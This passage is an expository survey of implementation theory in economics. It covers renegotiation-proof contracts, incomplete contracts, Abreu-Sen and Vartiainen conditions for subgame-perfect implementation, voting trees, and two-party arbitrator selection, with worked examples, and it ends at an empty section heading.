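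A designer who foresees this can repair the test. The certain good is now worth 3.5 more to the buyer than refusing if the quality is high and 2.5 more if it is low, so at a test price of 3 the buyer again accepts only if the quality is high. But the fine would have to rise above 11. With a fine of 12, a failed challenge sends 24 to the third party, and the buyer and seller would much rather write a new contract and keep the money. Maskin and Moore distinguish these two effects of renegotiation, losing preference reversals and losing punishments, and conclude that the second is usually more serious.

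They show that without a third party, a seller may not make a worthwhile investment. Suppose she can raise the good's value from 10 to 14 by investing 3 beforehand, and no court can verify the investment. A contract that fixes a price just under 14 and lets the buyer refuse delivery will not secure the investment, because the buyer will refuse even if she has invested, and then bargain for a lower price. With equal bargaining power, he pays 7 if she invested and 5 if she did not. Investing costs her 3 but raises the price by only 2, so she does not invest.

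No other contract does better if both parties are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average gains. Suppose the buyer acts as if the seller had not invested, while the seller acts as if she had. The contract must specify a single outcome for this combination, whichever of them is pretending. If she did invest, the buyer is pretending and must not gain by it, so the price after investment can be at most what he would end up paying. If she did not invest, she is pretending and must not gain by it, so the price without investment must be at least what she would end up receiving. The contract's terms are the same in both cases, and only the later bargaining differs. It yields at most 7 in one case and 5 in the other, so the two prices can differ by at most 2. In general, the seller recovers no more than half of the benefit she creates.

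A third party who collects money restores the incentive. The seller announces the value. If she says 10, that is the price. If she says 14, the buyer can either pay 14 or refuse, pay 8 to the third party, and then bargain freely with the seller. When the value is 14, refusing would leave him with 7 − 8 = −1, so he pays the 14. When the value is only 10, refusing leaves him with 5 − 8 = −3 and paying leaves him with 10 − 14 = −4, so he refuses. The seller then gets 5, when honesty would have brought her 10. She therefore tells the truth, and investing raises her price by 4. The scheme is vulnerable to collusion, because a buyer who had secretly arranged to get back more than 1 of the 8 would refuse in both cases.

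Without a third party, one side receives whatever the other pays, so a fixed fine cannot hurt both. A random payment can hurt both if they are risk-averse. Maskin and Moore have the buyer pay the seller a sum that depends on a lottery, with stakes so large that the buyer dreads paying and the seller benefits little from receiving the money. The draw has to be instantaneous, because the two would agree to cancel it if they had time. Maskin and Moore report that they disagree with each other about whether this would work in practice.

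They also disagree about whether renegotiation should constrain rational people. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, had argued that the parties' freedom to rescind a contract and write a new one severely limits how a contract can provide for its own revision. Maskin and Tirole ask why the parties could not give up that freedom. They could publicly register the contract with a clause that lets either party collect a large penalty from the other by producing evidence of a second contract. Each would then have a reason to inform on the other. Hart pointed out that they might trade through a middleman instead. Maskin and Tirole answer that the contract could ban such trades too, but only after someone has departed from equilibrium, so that the ban never blocks honest business. Their argument is logically sound, but it relies on a court to enforce waste that both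 parties want to avoid. Maskin and Tirole accept that renegotiation is pervasive in practice and say there is still no theory of why rational parties permit it.

Others tried to get around the limits with contracts that leave the trading decision to the parties. Serrano (2004) showed that this does not help achieve full implementation, because any contract that goes beyond what Maskin and Moore's constraints allow has bad equilibria.

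### What was at stake for the theory of incomplete contracts

Real contracts leave out many things that matter, and Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore based a theory of the firm on this fact. In their theory, the owner of an asset decides how to use it whenever the contract does not specify. Ownership therefore improves a party's position in later bargaining and encourages that party to invest beforehand. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, lists other questions that economists have tried to answer with incomplete contracts, such as who should hold authority within a firm and why governments grant patents when prizes would spread inventions more widely. If a staged game could achieve whatever a complete contract would, there would be no basis for these explanations.

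Economists had usually attributed the gaps to transaction costs, arguing that the parties cannot foresee every contingency, or that it would cost too much to write them all down or have a court verify them. Maskin and Tirole challenged the first explanation. Their predecessors' models also assume that the parties choose their investments by calculating expected payoffs, so the parties must know which payoffs are possible and how likely each is. They can then write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know them. One party supplies the details, the other may challenge them, and Moore and Repullo's theorem provides a game in which both have an incentive to tell the truth. Maskin and Tirole conclude that parties who can commit not to renegotiate lose nothing by being unable to describe future contingencies in advance.

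Tirole illustrates this with a research unit that may invent something worth V to a client, though neither can say in advance what it will be. Their contract can state that the unit will describe a technique once it has one, and that the client will then either buy it at a fixed price or turn it down. The parties can set any price up to V, so they can give the unit whatever incentive they like. But if they can renegotiate, the client will turn down any price above V/2 and bargain, so no contract can secure the unit more than half of V. Ownership then matters again, because without a contract the unit would get half if it owned its inventions and nothing if the client owned them.

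Even without renegotiation, the irrelevance result has a limit, because a mechanism can extract only information that affects somebody's preferences. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker whose widgets come out blue if he works and red if he shirks, though nobody cares about the colour. A contract that mentions colour can pay him for blue widgets and protect him from all other risk. If the parties did not foresee the colours, no later game can make up for the omission, because their preferences are the same whatever the colour. Maskin and Tirole note that the models in the incomplete-contracts literature do not rely on cases like this.

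Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, responded with a model intended to give incompleteness the rigorous basis critics had found lacking. Maskin (2002), in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, maintained that risk-averse parties who can foresee the probabilities of their payoffs do as well as if they could describe every contingency, even with renegotiation. Aghion and colleagues later renewed the case for ownership with a different argument, showing how badly small doubts about the state can damage the staged game. Hart meanwhile tried a different explanation of why contracts are incomplete, based on "reference points". According to *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* (Organizations and Markets, 2013), he and Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka argued that parties leave gaps deliberately because explicit clauses can make it harder to renegotiate later.

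## Test whether a rule can be reached by subgame-perfect play

A club that elects its president from a fixed list of candidates may be unable to fine its members. Moore and Repullo's theorem for economic environments does not cover such a club, and some rules cannot be implemented by any staged game. *Subgame Perfect Implementation: A Necessary and Almost Sufficient Condition* (Abreu and Sen, 1990) provides a test, Condition α, that a designer can apply to a rule before trying to build a game.

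### Condition α

Suppose a rule prescribes outcome a in state θ but not in state θ′. When the state changes from θ to θ′, someone must have a reason to deviate from the equilibrium that led to a. Maskin monotonicity requires a preference reversal that involves a itself. Condition α also accepts a reversal between two other outcomes, if a chain of outcomes leads from a to them.

Formally, there must be a set B of outcomes that includes everything the rule ever prescribes. For every such a, θ and θ′, there must also be outcomes a₀ = a, a₁, …, aₘ in B and agents i₁, …, iₘ, with agent iₖ taking the step from aₖ₋₁ to aₖ, such that:

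1. In θ, each agent iₖ likes aₖ₋₁ at least as much as aₖ.
2. In θ′, the last agent, iₘ, strictly prefers aₘ to aₘ₋₁.
3. In θ′, no agent iₖ has aₖ₋₁ as a favourite in B.
4. If everyone except iₘ has aₘ as a favourite in B in θ′, then either the chain has only one step or two different agents take its last two steps.

The clauses can be derived from any game that implements the rule, with B the set of outcomes the game can produce. Some equilibrium of the game leads to a in θ. The same strategies cannot be an equilibrium in θ′, so some agent i₁ gains by deviating there, which means that a is not that agent's favourite (clause 3). After the deviation, the old strategies lead to some outcome a₁. Agent i₁ had no reason to deviate in θ, and so likes a₁ no better than a in that state (clause 1). If the old strategies are still an equilibrium of the rest of the game in θ′, i₁ gains from the deviation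 only if i₁ now prefers a₁ to a, and the chain ends with a reversal (clause 2). If they are not, some agent gains by deviating later, and the argument repeats from a₁. It must stop because the game has finitely many stages.

Clause 4 is more technical. When one agent takes several steps in a row, those steps may amount to a single deviation, so Abreu and Sen shorten the chain. If all agents have strict rankings, the designer can ignore this clause, because any chain that satisfies the other three can be padded with idle steps to satisfy this one too.

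Maskin monotonicity is the case m = 1, in which a single agent likes a at least as much as a₁ in θ and strictly prefers a₁ in θ′. Clause 3 then follows from clause 2, and clause 4 holds automatically. Longer chains are possible only because a staged game lets one agent react to another's deviation.

### A rule that needs a chain of three steps

Vartiainen (2007), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation: A Full Characterization*, gives an example with three agents and two states:

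| Agent | State θ, best to worst | State θ′, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e | a, b, c, d, e |
| 2 | a, b, c, d, e | a, b, c, d, e |
| 3 | e, c, b, a, d | b, c, e, a, d |

The rule is the Borda count, with 5 points for first place and 1 for last. In θ, a beats b by 12 points to 11. In θ′, b beats a by 13 to 12. Monotonicity fails because a no longer wins in θ′, even though it has not fallen in anyone's ranking. Agent 3 still ranks a above d and below everything else.

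The chain runs a, d, e, b, and agents 3, 1 and 3 take the steps in that order. In θ, agent 3 prefers a to d, agent 1 prefers d to e, and agent 3 prefers e to b. In θ′, agent 3 prefers b to e, which is the reversal. Agent 3's favourite in θ′ is b and agent 1's is a, so at each step the agent who moves prefers some other outcome to the one where the step begins.

The designer uses this chain as the test that follows an objection in Moore and Repullo's general game. If everyone announces θ and a, the outcome is a, but agent 3 may object by announcing θ′ instead. Agent 1 then either lets the outcome be d or moves the game on. If agent 1 moves it on, agent 3 either lets the outcome be e or moves the game on again, to b. At each of these two later stages, the agents may also raise flags. If at least two of the three raise them, whoever brought the game to that stage chooses any outcome in B. Any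 other combination of messages starts a contest in which the agent who names the highest number chooses.

Suppose agent 3 objects when the true state is θ. He doesn't want to move from e to b, and agent 1 doesn't want to move from d to e, so there is an equilibrium in which the game stops at d. Agent 3 prefers a to d, so he gains nothing by objecting.

Now suppose the state is θ′ and everyone has falsely announced θ. After an objection, agent 3 would not leave the outcome at e, because he prefers b. Agents 1 and 2 would not accept b either, because each would name a high number to get a. So in the only equilibrium of the last stage, all three raise their flags and agent 1 chooses a. Agent 1 foresees this and will not leave the outcome at d one stage earlier. The only equilibrium of that stage also has all three raising their flags, which lets agent 3 choose b, so he gains by exposing the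 lie.

### A rule that no staged game can implement

Consider three voters and a rule that gives 5 points for first place, 3 for second and none for third:

| Voter | State θ | State θ′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| 2 | c, b, a | c, a, b |
| 3 | c, b, a | c, a, b |

In θ, c wins with 10 points to 9 for b and 5 for a. In θ′, a wins with 11 points to 10 for c. Voters 2 and 3 reverse their preferences over a and b between θ and θ′, but no chain leads from c to that reversal. Neither of them can take the first step, because c is their favourite in θ′. Voter 1 cannot take it either, because she would have to move to something she likes no better than c in θ, where c is her last choice.

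The same reasoning applies to any actual game. If an equilibrium leads to c in θ, voter 1 cannot escape c, her worst outcome, by deviating. Her preferences are the same in θ′, and the other two voters still get their favourite outcome and have no reason to deviate, so c remains an equilibrium outcome.

Whether a rule passes this test has little to do with whether it is good. *Subgame Perfect Implementation: A New Result* (Wu, 2011) constructs a rule for four agents that satisfies Condition α and no veto power, even though in one state all four prefer another outcome to the one the rule prescribes.

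### What "almost sufficient" left open

Abreu and Sen proved that every implementable rule satisfies Condition α, and that with three or more agents any rule that also satisfies no veto power is implementable. But a rule can be implementable without satisfying no veto power, so their theorem could not settle cases like the Borda example. That rule violates no veto power because it prescribes b in θ′, where two of the three agents rank a first.

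Vartiainen closed the gap with two weaker requirements. One, unanimity, requires the rule to prescribe any outcome in B that is everybody's favourite. Nobody would deviate from strategies that led to such an outcome, so no game could exclude it.

The other requirement deals with indifference. Suppose agents 1 and 2 like a and b equally and prefer them to everything else, while agent 3 ranks both at the bottom, with a above b in θ and b above a in θ′. A Borda count that gives each outcome one point for every outcome below it can select a in θ and some third outcome c in θ′. This rule satisfies Maskin monotonicity, yet no game implements it. In θ, agent 3 cannot get anything better than a by deviating, so he can reach only a or b. In θ′, the best he can reach is b, and agents 1 and 2 like no outcome better than b. So b is an equilibrium outcome in θ′, although the rule does not select it.

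Vartiainen's Condition α* adds a clause to Condition α for the case where only one agent would want to move away from a in θ′ and the chain has a single step. If the best outcome this agent could reach by deviating is also a favourite of everyone else, the rule must prescribe it. With three or more agents, a rule is implementable in subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if it satisfies Condition α* and unanimity. A modified version of Moore and Repullo's game implements every such rule, though it still relies on the contest to name the highest number.

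With strict rankings the extra clause never matters, because agents 1 and 2 each have only one favourite. If every outcome also wins in some state, unanimity follows from Condition α, and only the first three clauses of that condition need to be checked. The two-agent case needs separate treatment. For example, Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, designed a game for one compromise rule.

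### Which voting rules pass

The number of possible chains grows quickly with the number of voters and candidates, so checking them by hand soon becomes impractical. Vartiainen (2006), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation of Voting Rules via Randomized Mechanisms*, found a much simpler test for games that may use lotteries. The assumptions are as follows:

- At least three voters know one another's preferences. They may have any strict rankings of three or more candidates, and they judge lotteries by expected utility.
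- There is a limit to how nearly indifferent a voter can be between two candidates, so that a single small probability can serve for all voters.
- The rule depends only on the rankings, treats all candidates alike and never prescribes a lottery, though it may declare ties. Lotteries occur only after somebody has deviated.
- A rule passes only if games exist for every number of voters from three upwards.

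The rule passes if it selects alternative a in θ′ whenever it selects a in θ and every voter either ranks a last in θ or ranks it first in θ′.

This condition is necessary because any chain would otherwise get stuck at a, as it did at c in the three-voter example. It is also sufficient, because a single voter who meets neither description can start a chain. Her step leads from a to a lottery that almost certainly elects her least favourite candidate in θ but gives every candidate some chance. She prefers a to this lottery in θ. Since the states differ, some voter prefers a candidate x to another, y, in θ but prefers y to x in θ′. The next step moves a little probability from x to y, which makes the lottery worse for this voter in θ and better in θ′. Neither lottery can be anyone's favourite, because each might elect any candidate.

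In the table, one candidate beats another if a strict majority prefers him or her. The definitions are Vartiainen's.

| Rule | Whom it selects | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Any scoring rule, such as plurality or Borda | Highest total of points for places | Fails |
| Top cycle | The smallest group whose members each beat everyone outside it | Passes |
| Uncovered set | Anyone whom no rival both beats and outdoes by beating all the same opponents | Passes |
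| Plurality with runoff | The majority choice between the two candidates with most first places | Passes |
| Copeland | Whoever beats the most rivals | Fails |
| Kramer | Whoever gets most votes in his or her best pairwise contest | Fails |
| Simpson | Whoever gets most votes in his or her worst pairwise contest | Fails |

The top cycle passes the test. If a is in the top cycle in θ, at most half of the voters rank it last there, because otherwise every other candidate would beat it. If all the other voters rank a first in θ′, then at least half of the voters do so, no candidate beats a, and a is in the top cycle in θ′ too.

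More generally, a rule passes if it selects the candidate who beats all the others whenever there is one, and never selects a candidate whom at least half of the voters rank last.

Copeland's rule fails when the voters split exactly in half. Suppose two voters rank the candidates a, b, c and two rank them c, b, a. Every pairwise contest is a tie, so the rule selects all three. If the second pair change to c, a, b, then a beats b by four votes to none and becomes the only winner. But two voters ranked c last before the change and the other two rank it first afterwards, so c would have to remain selected. This failure depends on an even number of voters, although Vartiainen remarks that the negative results do not. With an odd number, a candidate whom most voters rank last beats nobody and cannot win, so the rule meets the general condition above and passes the test.

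No choice of points can rescue the scoring rules. Suppose the three places are worth s₁, s₂ and s₃ points, and twelve voters choose among three candidates. Vartiainen's proof applies the test three times:

| Rankings in θ | Change in θ′ | What keeping c requires |
|---|---|---|
| Four each of abc, cab and cba | cba becomes cab | s₂ is at most halfway between s₃ and s₁ |
| Six each of abc and cba | cba becomes cab | s₂ = s₃ |
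| Four each of abc, bac and cab | bac becomes abc | Impossible |

The first two cases leave only the plurality rule, which counts only first places. In the third case, plurality produces a three-way tie in θ, but a then gets eight first places to c's four and wins alone.

Other families of rules include both implementable and non-implementable ones. Núñez and Sanver (2020) found that whether a compromise rule is implementable depends on the threshold of support it requires.

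These results favour voting rules based on majority contests over those based on points, but only if one accepts subgame perfection as a prediction of how people vote. Palfrey and Srivastava, with Matthew Jackson, returned to their one-shot games in which players avoid weakly dominated strategies. They could implement plurality but not the top cycle once they excluded contests to name the highest number. Vartiainen also shows that staged games with lotteries can implement the attractive voting rules that Palfrey and Srivastava had given as examples of what staged games cannot implement.

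### Why two results on competitive markets disagree

Even with plenty of private goods, the game may be unable to reach a preference reversal. The *Walrasian correspondence* assigns to each economy every allocation that a competitive market could produce. At some prices, each agent gets the best bundle he or she can afford, and the market clears. Moore and Repullo showed that a staged game can implement this rule, but Bochet (2003), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation and the Walrasian Correspondence*, showed that in general none can.

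Bochet's counterexample has two agents and two goods, x and y. Each agent starts with two units of each good, so there are four units of each in total. Agent 2 always values a unit of x twice as much as a unit of y. In one state, agent 1 values the two goods equally. In the other, she values each of the first four units of y as much as a unit of x, and each further unit a third as much.

Let x cost 2 and y cost 1, so that each agent has 6 to spend. In the state where agent 1's interest in y drops off, she buys four units of y and one of x. Agent 2 is content with the remaining three units of x, so this is a Walrasian allocation. In the state where agent 1's interest never drops off, she would rather have five units of y and half a unit of x, which cost the same. The economy has only four units of y, but the definition of a Walrasian allocation does not limit her demand to that supply. The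 allocation is therefore no longer Walrasian, and the rule cannot select it.

No game can implement this rule. Agent 1's preferences differ between the states only over bundles with more than four units of y, and no outcome of a game can give her such a bundle. The two states are therefore identical over all feasible outcomes, so every game has the same equilibria in both. Bochet (2007) concludes that the rule is not implementable under any equilibrium concept in the implementation literature, including subgame perfection.

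Both results are correct because Moore and Repullo rule out such cases by assumption. They distinguish two states only if preferences over feasible outcomes differ, and their definition of an economic environment requires a preference reversal between two feasible outcomes. Bochet assumes only that preferences are continuous and convex and that people always want more.

Bochet offers a milder assumption that also restores the positive result, which is that utility functions are differentiable, so indifference curves have no kinks. In the counterexample, agent 1's indifference curve has a kink at exactly four units of y. Without the kink, the curve's slope just inside the feasible set would show how much she would give up for a little more y, even though no more is available.

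For three or more agents with such preferences, Bochet designed a three-stage game based on this idea. Everyone announces prices and an allocation. If they agree and the allocation gives somebody none of some good, one agent may challenge it by offering a second agent the chance to retrade at new prices, which make the good the second agent would like more of more expensive. If the second agent was content at the old prices, she will sell some of that good, and the challenger ends up with nothing. If she had wanted more than the economy contains, there are new prices at which she prefers to keep what she has, and the challenger gains. Agents therefore have a reason to challenge only allocations that are not Walrasian.

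## Choose which moves the others can see

At each stage of a game, the designer can have the agents move at the same time, so that nobody sees the others' choices, or one at a time, so that each agent sees the earlier moves. The theorems that cover the most rules rely on hidden moves. Games of perfect information, in which no moves are hidden, can implement fewer rules, but the agents can solve these games by working backwards from the end.

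### What hidden moves gain and cost

In the general games described so far, all the agents announce a state at the same time, so nobody can adapt an announcement to what the others have said. The contest to name the highest number also needs hidden moves. If the agents took turns, the last could always name a higher number and so choose the outcome.

Hidden moves also let a designer make use of outcomes that nobody wants. Glazer and Rubinstein (1996), in *An Extensive Game as a Guide for Solving a Normal Game*, give an example with two agents and two states:

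| State | Agent 1, best to worst | Agent 2, best to worst | Rule prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | d, b, c, a | b, c, d, a | c |
| β | b, c, d, a | d, c, b, a | b |

A one-shot game implements this rule. Agent 1 picks a row and agent 2 a column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | a | b |
| **Bottom** | c | d |

In α, agent 1 does better with Bottom whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 then prefers c to d and plays Left. In β, agent 2 does better with Right whatever agent 1 does, and agent 1 then prefers b to d and plays Top.

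No game of perfect information can do the same. Both agents always rank a last, so neither would choose it over another available outcome, and the designer can delete it from the tree. Suppose the remaining tree has equilibrium strategies that lead to c in α and others that lead to b in β, and consider the pair made up of agent 1's strategy for β and agent 2's strategy for α. This pair must lead to c, because in α agent 1 must not gain by switching to her β strategy, and c is already the worst outcome left for her. It must also lead to b, because in β agent 2 must not gain by switching to his α strategy, and b is the worst outcome left for him. But a pair of strategies leads to only one outcome. In the one-shot game, a can remain in a cell of the table because neither agent chooses it alone.

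When moves are hidden, agents must guess what the others are doing at that moment. Catonini and Penta (2024) point out in *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction* that backward induction, strictly speaking, applies only to games with perfect information, although economists invoke its logic much more widely. They propose a substitute for games without perfect information, which analysts can also compute by working backward from the end of the game.

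In a finite game of perfect information where all agents have strict rankings, backward induction leads to exactly one outcome in each state. The designer therefore has no bad equilibria to eliminate, but cannot implement a rule that allows several outcomes in the same state.

### Which rules can be implemented in the open

Two moves can be enough to implement a rule that no one-shot game can. Suppose a committee of three must choose among a, b and c:

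| Voter | State θ, best to worst | State θ′, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| 2 | b, c, a | b, c, a |
| 3 | c, a, b | a, c, b |

The rule prescribes b in θ and a in θ′. It is not monotonic, because b does not fall in anyone's ranking when the state changes from θ to θ′. Let voter 1 either choose b or pass, and if she passes, let voter 3 choose between a and c. In θ he would choose c, which voter 1 likes less than b, so she chooses b. In θ′ he would choose a, her favourite, so she passes.

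Herrero and Srivastava (1992), in *Implementation via backward induction*, studied in general which rules such trees can implement. With strict rankings and finite trees, backward induction gives the requirement that either the rule always prescribes the same outcome, or the same agent always gets their favourite from a menu, where each item is the outcome of a simpler rule that a tree can also implement. In the committee example, voter 1's menu consists of b and whichever of a and c voter 3 prefers.

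This description is exact but of limited use to a designer who does not yet have a tree. Conditions that refer only to the rule and the agents' rankings are cumbersome and, in most settings, practically impossible to check. Condition α and unanimity can still rule out a tree, because every game of perfect information is also a staged game.

### Voting in stages

Much of what is known about these trees comes from voting. In a *binary voting tree*, a committee holds a series of ballots, each between two options, and each result determines the next ballot or ends the process. In the 1950s, Robin Farquharson worked out how people who know one another's rankings should vote in such a tree. He called this "sophisticated" voting, and it amounts to backward induction from the last ballots.

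In state θ, the committee's majorities form a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Suppose the committee first votes between a and b, then between the winner and c. Since c would beat a in the second ballot but lose to b, the first ballot is in effect a choice between c and b. Voters 1 and 2 prefer b, so voter 1 votes for b over her favourite, a. If all three voters had voted for the option they preferred in each ballot, a would have won the first and c, voter 1's last choice, the second.

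The result depends on the order of the ballots:

| First ballot | Joins last | Winner if all vote honestly | Winner if all look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | c | c | b |
| b against c | a | a | c |
| a against c | b | b | a |

A chair who wants c to win should introduce it last if voters are honest, but doing so guarantees its defeat if they look ahead. In a cycle, the chair can obtain any of the three outcomes with either kind of voter by setting the order. In θ′ the order makes no difference, because a beats both rivals and so wins every ballot it appears in. The tree that starts with a against b therefore implements the same rule as the two-move game above, while also giving voter 2 a say.

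The designer must still decide whether the voters see one another's votes. If they vote secretly, there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which all three vote for c in the last ballot even though two of them prefer b, because nobody can change the result alone. Farquharson excluded this equilibrium by assuming voters discard dominated strategies. Hervé Moulin later studied voting games in which repeatedly discarding such strategies leaves only one outcome.

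A designer who does not want to rely on that assumption can take the votes aloud, one after another. Backward induction then leads to the majority's choice in each ballot, because if the majority needs one more vote, the next supporter to speak will provide it. Individual votes are less predictable, because early voters may know that their votes will not be needed. Jörg Spenkuch and colleagues found evidence of this in the United States Senate, where early voters tend to abandon the party line and leave later voters to supply the majority. Such free-riding can defeat a bill that most senators want if too few of the later voters support it.

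Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen proved that a game of perfect information can implement any social choice function that a general kind of binary voting procedure can produce. In *A social choice function implementable via backward induction*, Coughlan and Le Breton use this theorem to show that such a game can be quite selective, by constructing a procedure whose winner always belongs to the ultimate uncovered set. This set contains the candidates who remain after one removes every covered candidate and repeats the process among those left until none is covered.

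### How close a tree can get to the Copeland winner

If every candidate appears somewhere in the tree, the winner always belongs to the top cycle, because a member of the top cycle never loses to an outsider. But the winner may be a rather weak member of the top cycle, and the tree cannot always select the Copeland winner, the candidate who beats the most rivals.

Suppose there are nine candidates in three groups of three. Everyone in group A beats everyone in group B, everyone in B beats everyone in C, and everyone in C beats everyone in A. Contests within a group don't affect which group the winner comes from, because whoever wins such a contest belongs to the same group and does equally well against outsiders. If the tree elects someone from A, let the three members of A beat one another in a circle, and let one member of B beat the other two. The winner then has 3 + 1 = 4 victories, but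 the strongest candidate in B has 3 + 2 = 5. If the tree elects someone from B or C instead, the same construction works with the groups relabelled.

Moulin showed that eight candidates are already too many for a tree to always elect a Copeland winner. With larger groups of m candidates each, the tree can elect a candidate with about 1.5m victories when another has about 2m. Felix Fischer, Ariel Procaccia and Alex Samorodnitsky proved in 2011 that when there are many candidates, no tree can guarantee a winner with much more than three quarters of the Copeland winner's victories.

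Known trees do far worse than this limit. In 2014, Jennifer Iglesias, Nathaniel Ince and Po-Shen Loh constructed one that guarantees the winner a number of victories proportional to the square root of the number of candidates, a large improvement on earlier trees. Yet some candidate always wins at least half of their contests. If a committee could trust its members to vote honestly, it could guarantee a winner with more victories by counting Copeland scores directly.

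### Why a tree is easier to solve than a table

An agent facing a one-shot game can sometimes solve it by crossing out dominated strategies, then those that have become dominated, and so on, but it is hard to know where to start. Glazer and Rubinstein show that a game tree provides this information.

They define a *guide* as a list of instructions for solving a one-shot game. Each instruction names an agent and a set of that agent's strategies to compare. One of these strategies must be at least as good as the others whatever remaining strategies the other agents play, and the others in the set are eliminated. The guide fixes the order of the comparisons but not their results, which depend on the agents' preferences.

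For example, a guide for the club's party game, in which the secretary sees the treasurer's booking, could have four steps:

1. The secretary compares "always Friday" with "match him". They differ only if he books Saturday, when matching gives her a party, so "match him" survives.
2. She compares "always Saturday" with "do the opposite". They too differ only if he books Saturday, and "always Saturday" survives.
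3. She compares the two survivors, which differ only if he books Friday. "Match him" wins again.
4. The treasurer compares Friday with Saturday, knowing that she will match him, and picks the day he prefers.

These are the comparisons she would make at her two information sets, followed by his comparison at the start. Their order is the same whichever days the officers prefer.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that this works whenever nobody is indifferent between outcomes. From any one-shot game and guide, one can build a tree by making the last instruction the first move and working backwards through the list. Backward induction in the tree then makes the same comparisons as the guide and reaches the same outcome. Conversely, one can derive a guide from any tree of perfect information. So a game of perfect information can implement a social choice function if and only if some one-shot game can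 do so with the same guide in every state.

This explains the failure in the example with outcomes a, b, c and d. In state α, only agent 1 has a dominated strategy at the start, so elimination must begin with her, but in state β it must begin with agent 2. No single guide covers both states, so no tree can implement the rule.

Glazer and Rubinstein argue that a tree may therefore be simpler for its players than the equivalent table, because it shows them which comparison to make first. This is a good argument for open moves, but it covers only one kind of complexity. A tree may be very long, and each comparison helps a player only if they trust the others to make the later ones correctly.

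The loss from insisting on open moves shrinks further if the designer can accept a small probability of the wrong outcome. *Virtual implementation* requires only that the game produce the prescribed outcome with probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima designed a one-shot game for this purpose. Each agent reports their own preferences once, then everybody's preferences many times. The first report has a tiny chance of affecting the outcome, in a way that makes honesty strictly best. Each later report controls only a small share of the remaining probability. The first agent to depart from the initial reports suffers a penalty larger than any gain from one share, so nobody wants to be the first to lie.

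In *Virtual Implementation in Backwards Induction*, Glazer and Perry (1996) modify this game so that agents move in turn. They show that a finite game of perfect information can virtually implement almost any social choice function. Glazer and Rubinstein's equivalence explains why the modification was possible, since Abreu and Matsushima's elimination follows the same order in every state. But approximating the social choice function more closely requires more rounds of reports, and agents have to reason backwards through all of them.

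### Two parties choosing an arbitrator

With two agents and no money, the designer has no third person to collect fines and no majority to identify a liar. Choosing an arbitrator is a common case. Under a widely used procedure called veto-rank, the two parties receive a list with an odd number of candidates, n. Each party secretly strikes out (n − 1)/2 names and ranks the rest. The job goes to the candidate with the best combined rank among those neither party struck out.

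Suppose the first party ranks five candidates a, b, c, d, e and the second ranks them c, b, a, d, e. If both honestly veto d and e, the other three tie. But if the first party expects the second to veto d and e, it would veto b and c instead to secure a. The second, expecting the same of the first, would veto a and b to secure c. If both do this, only d and e survive, and they end up with d, whom both rank fourth.

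Geoffroy de Clippel, Kfir Eliaz and Brian Knight analysed the problems with veto-rank in 2014 and proposed *shortlisting* as an alternative. One party lists (n + 1)/2 of the candidates, and the other chooses from this shortlist. The first party can obtain any candidate whom the second ranks above at least (n − 1)/2 others, by listing that candidate with (n − 1)/2 of those others. With five candidates, the result is the first party's favourite among the second party's top three. Each party gets one of its three best candidates, because two sets of three out of five must overlap. The result is also efficient, because if both parties preferred another candidate, the first party could obtain that candidate instead. They also compared the procedures in the laboratory, and the results favoured shortlisting.

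The outcome still depends on who goes first. In the example, the first party would list a, d and e and get a. If the second party drew up the list, it would name c, d and e and get c. Neither order leads to b, whom both parties rank second and who looks like the natural compromise.

### The multimatum

Echenique and Núñez remove the first mover's advantage by allowing one counter-offer. In their *multimatum*, the first agent offers a set of outcomes. The second either picks one of them, which ends the game, or proposes another set that is at least as large. The first agent must then choose from that set.

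These rules lead to b when applied to the five candidates. If the first party offers three names or fewer, the second can reply with c, d and e, and the first has to take c. The first party therefore does better to offer a, b, d and e, from which the second party's favourite is b. A counter-offer must also contain four names, so it must include a or b, both of which the first party prefers to c.

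Echenique and Núñez prove their theorem for infinite sets of outcomes, such as locations or budget shares. They measure how good an outcome is for an agent by the share of all outcomes that the agent likes no better. A *compromise* is an outcome that maximises the smaller of the two agents' shares. Suppose the outcomes are the numbers from 0 to 1, and outcome x gives the first agent utility 1 − x and the second √x. The first agent prefers lower numbers and the second higher ones, so their shares at x are 1 − x and x, and the compromise is 1/2. Replacing √x with x wouldn't change the compromise, because it depends only on the agents' rankings. But it would change the outcome that equalises their utilities from about 0.38 to 1/2.

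In equilibrium, the first agent offers the set from 0 to 1/2. The second agent's best choice from it is 1/2. A counter-offer must also have length at least 1/2. The best one for the second agent is the set from 1/2 to 1, from which the first agent would choose 1/2, so the second agent gains nothing by rejecting the offer.

The first agent cannot do better with any other offer. An offer of length m must contain a number at least as high as m, which the second agent can pick. Alternatively, the second agent can counter with the set from 1 − m to 1, which is small when the offer is small and leaves the first agent with 1 − m. The second agent therefore gets at least the larger of m and 1 − m, which is smallest when m is 1/2.

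No one-shot game could fully implement this rule, because the rule is not monotonic. If the second agent's ideal point moves from 1 to 1/2, the outcome 1/2 becomes that agent's favourite and stays where it was in the first agent's ranking. Monotonicity would require the rule to keep choosing 1/2, but the rule chooses 1/3 instead.

The multimatum's main weakness is that somebody has to decide how to measure the size of a set. In the example with 1 − x and √x, if the designer counts the numbers from 0 to 1/4 as half of the total, the compromise becomes 1/4. Echenique and Núñez show that, with a suitable measure, any efficient outcome that is neither agent's favourite can be a compromise. They say the measure should be a natural one that both sides accept. Agreeing on a measure is plausible for land or money, but two parties who disagree about policy may well disagree about the measure too.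 Their theorem also assumes that, at any compromise, each agent would prefer some nearby outcome. The game is still easier to use than most of those in the previous sections, because nobody has to punish anyone.

### A bargaining rule that no game can fully implement

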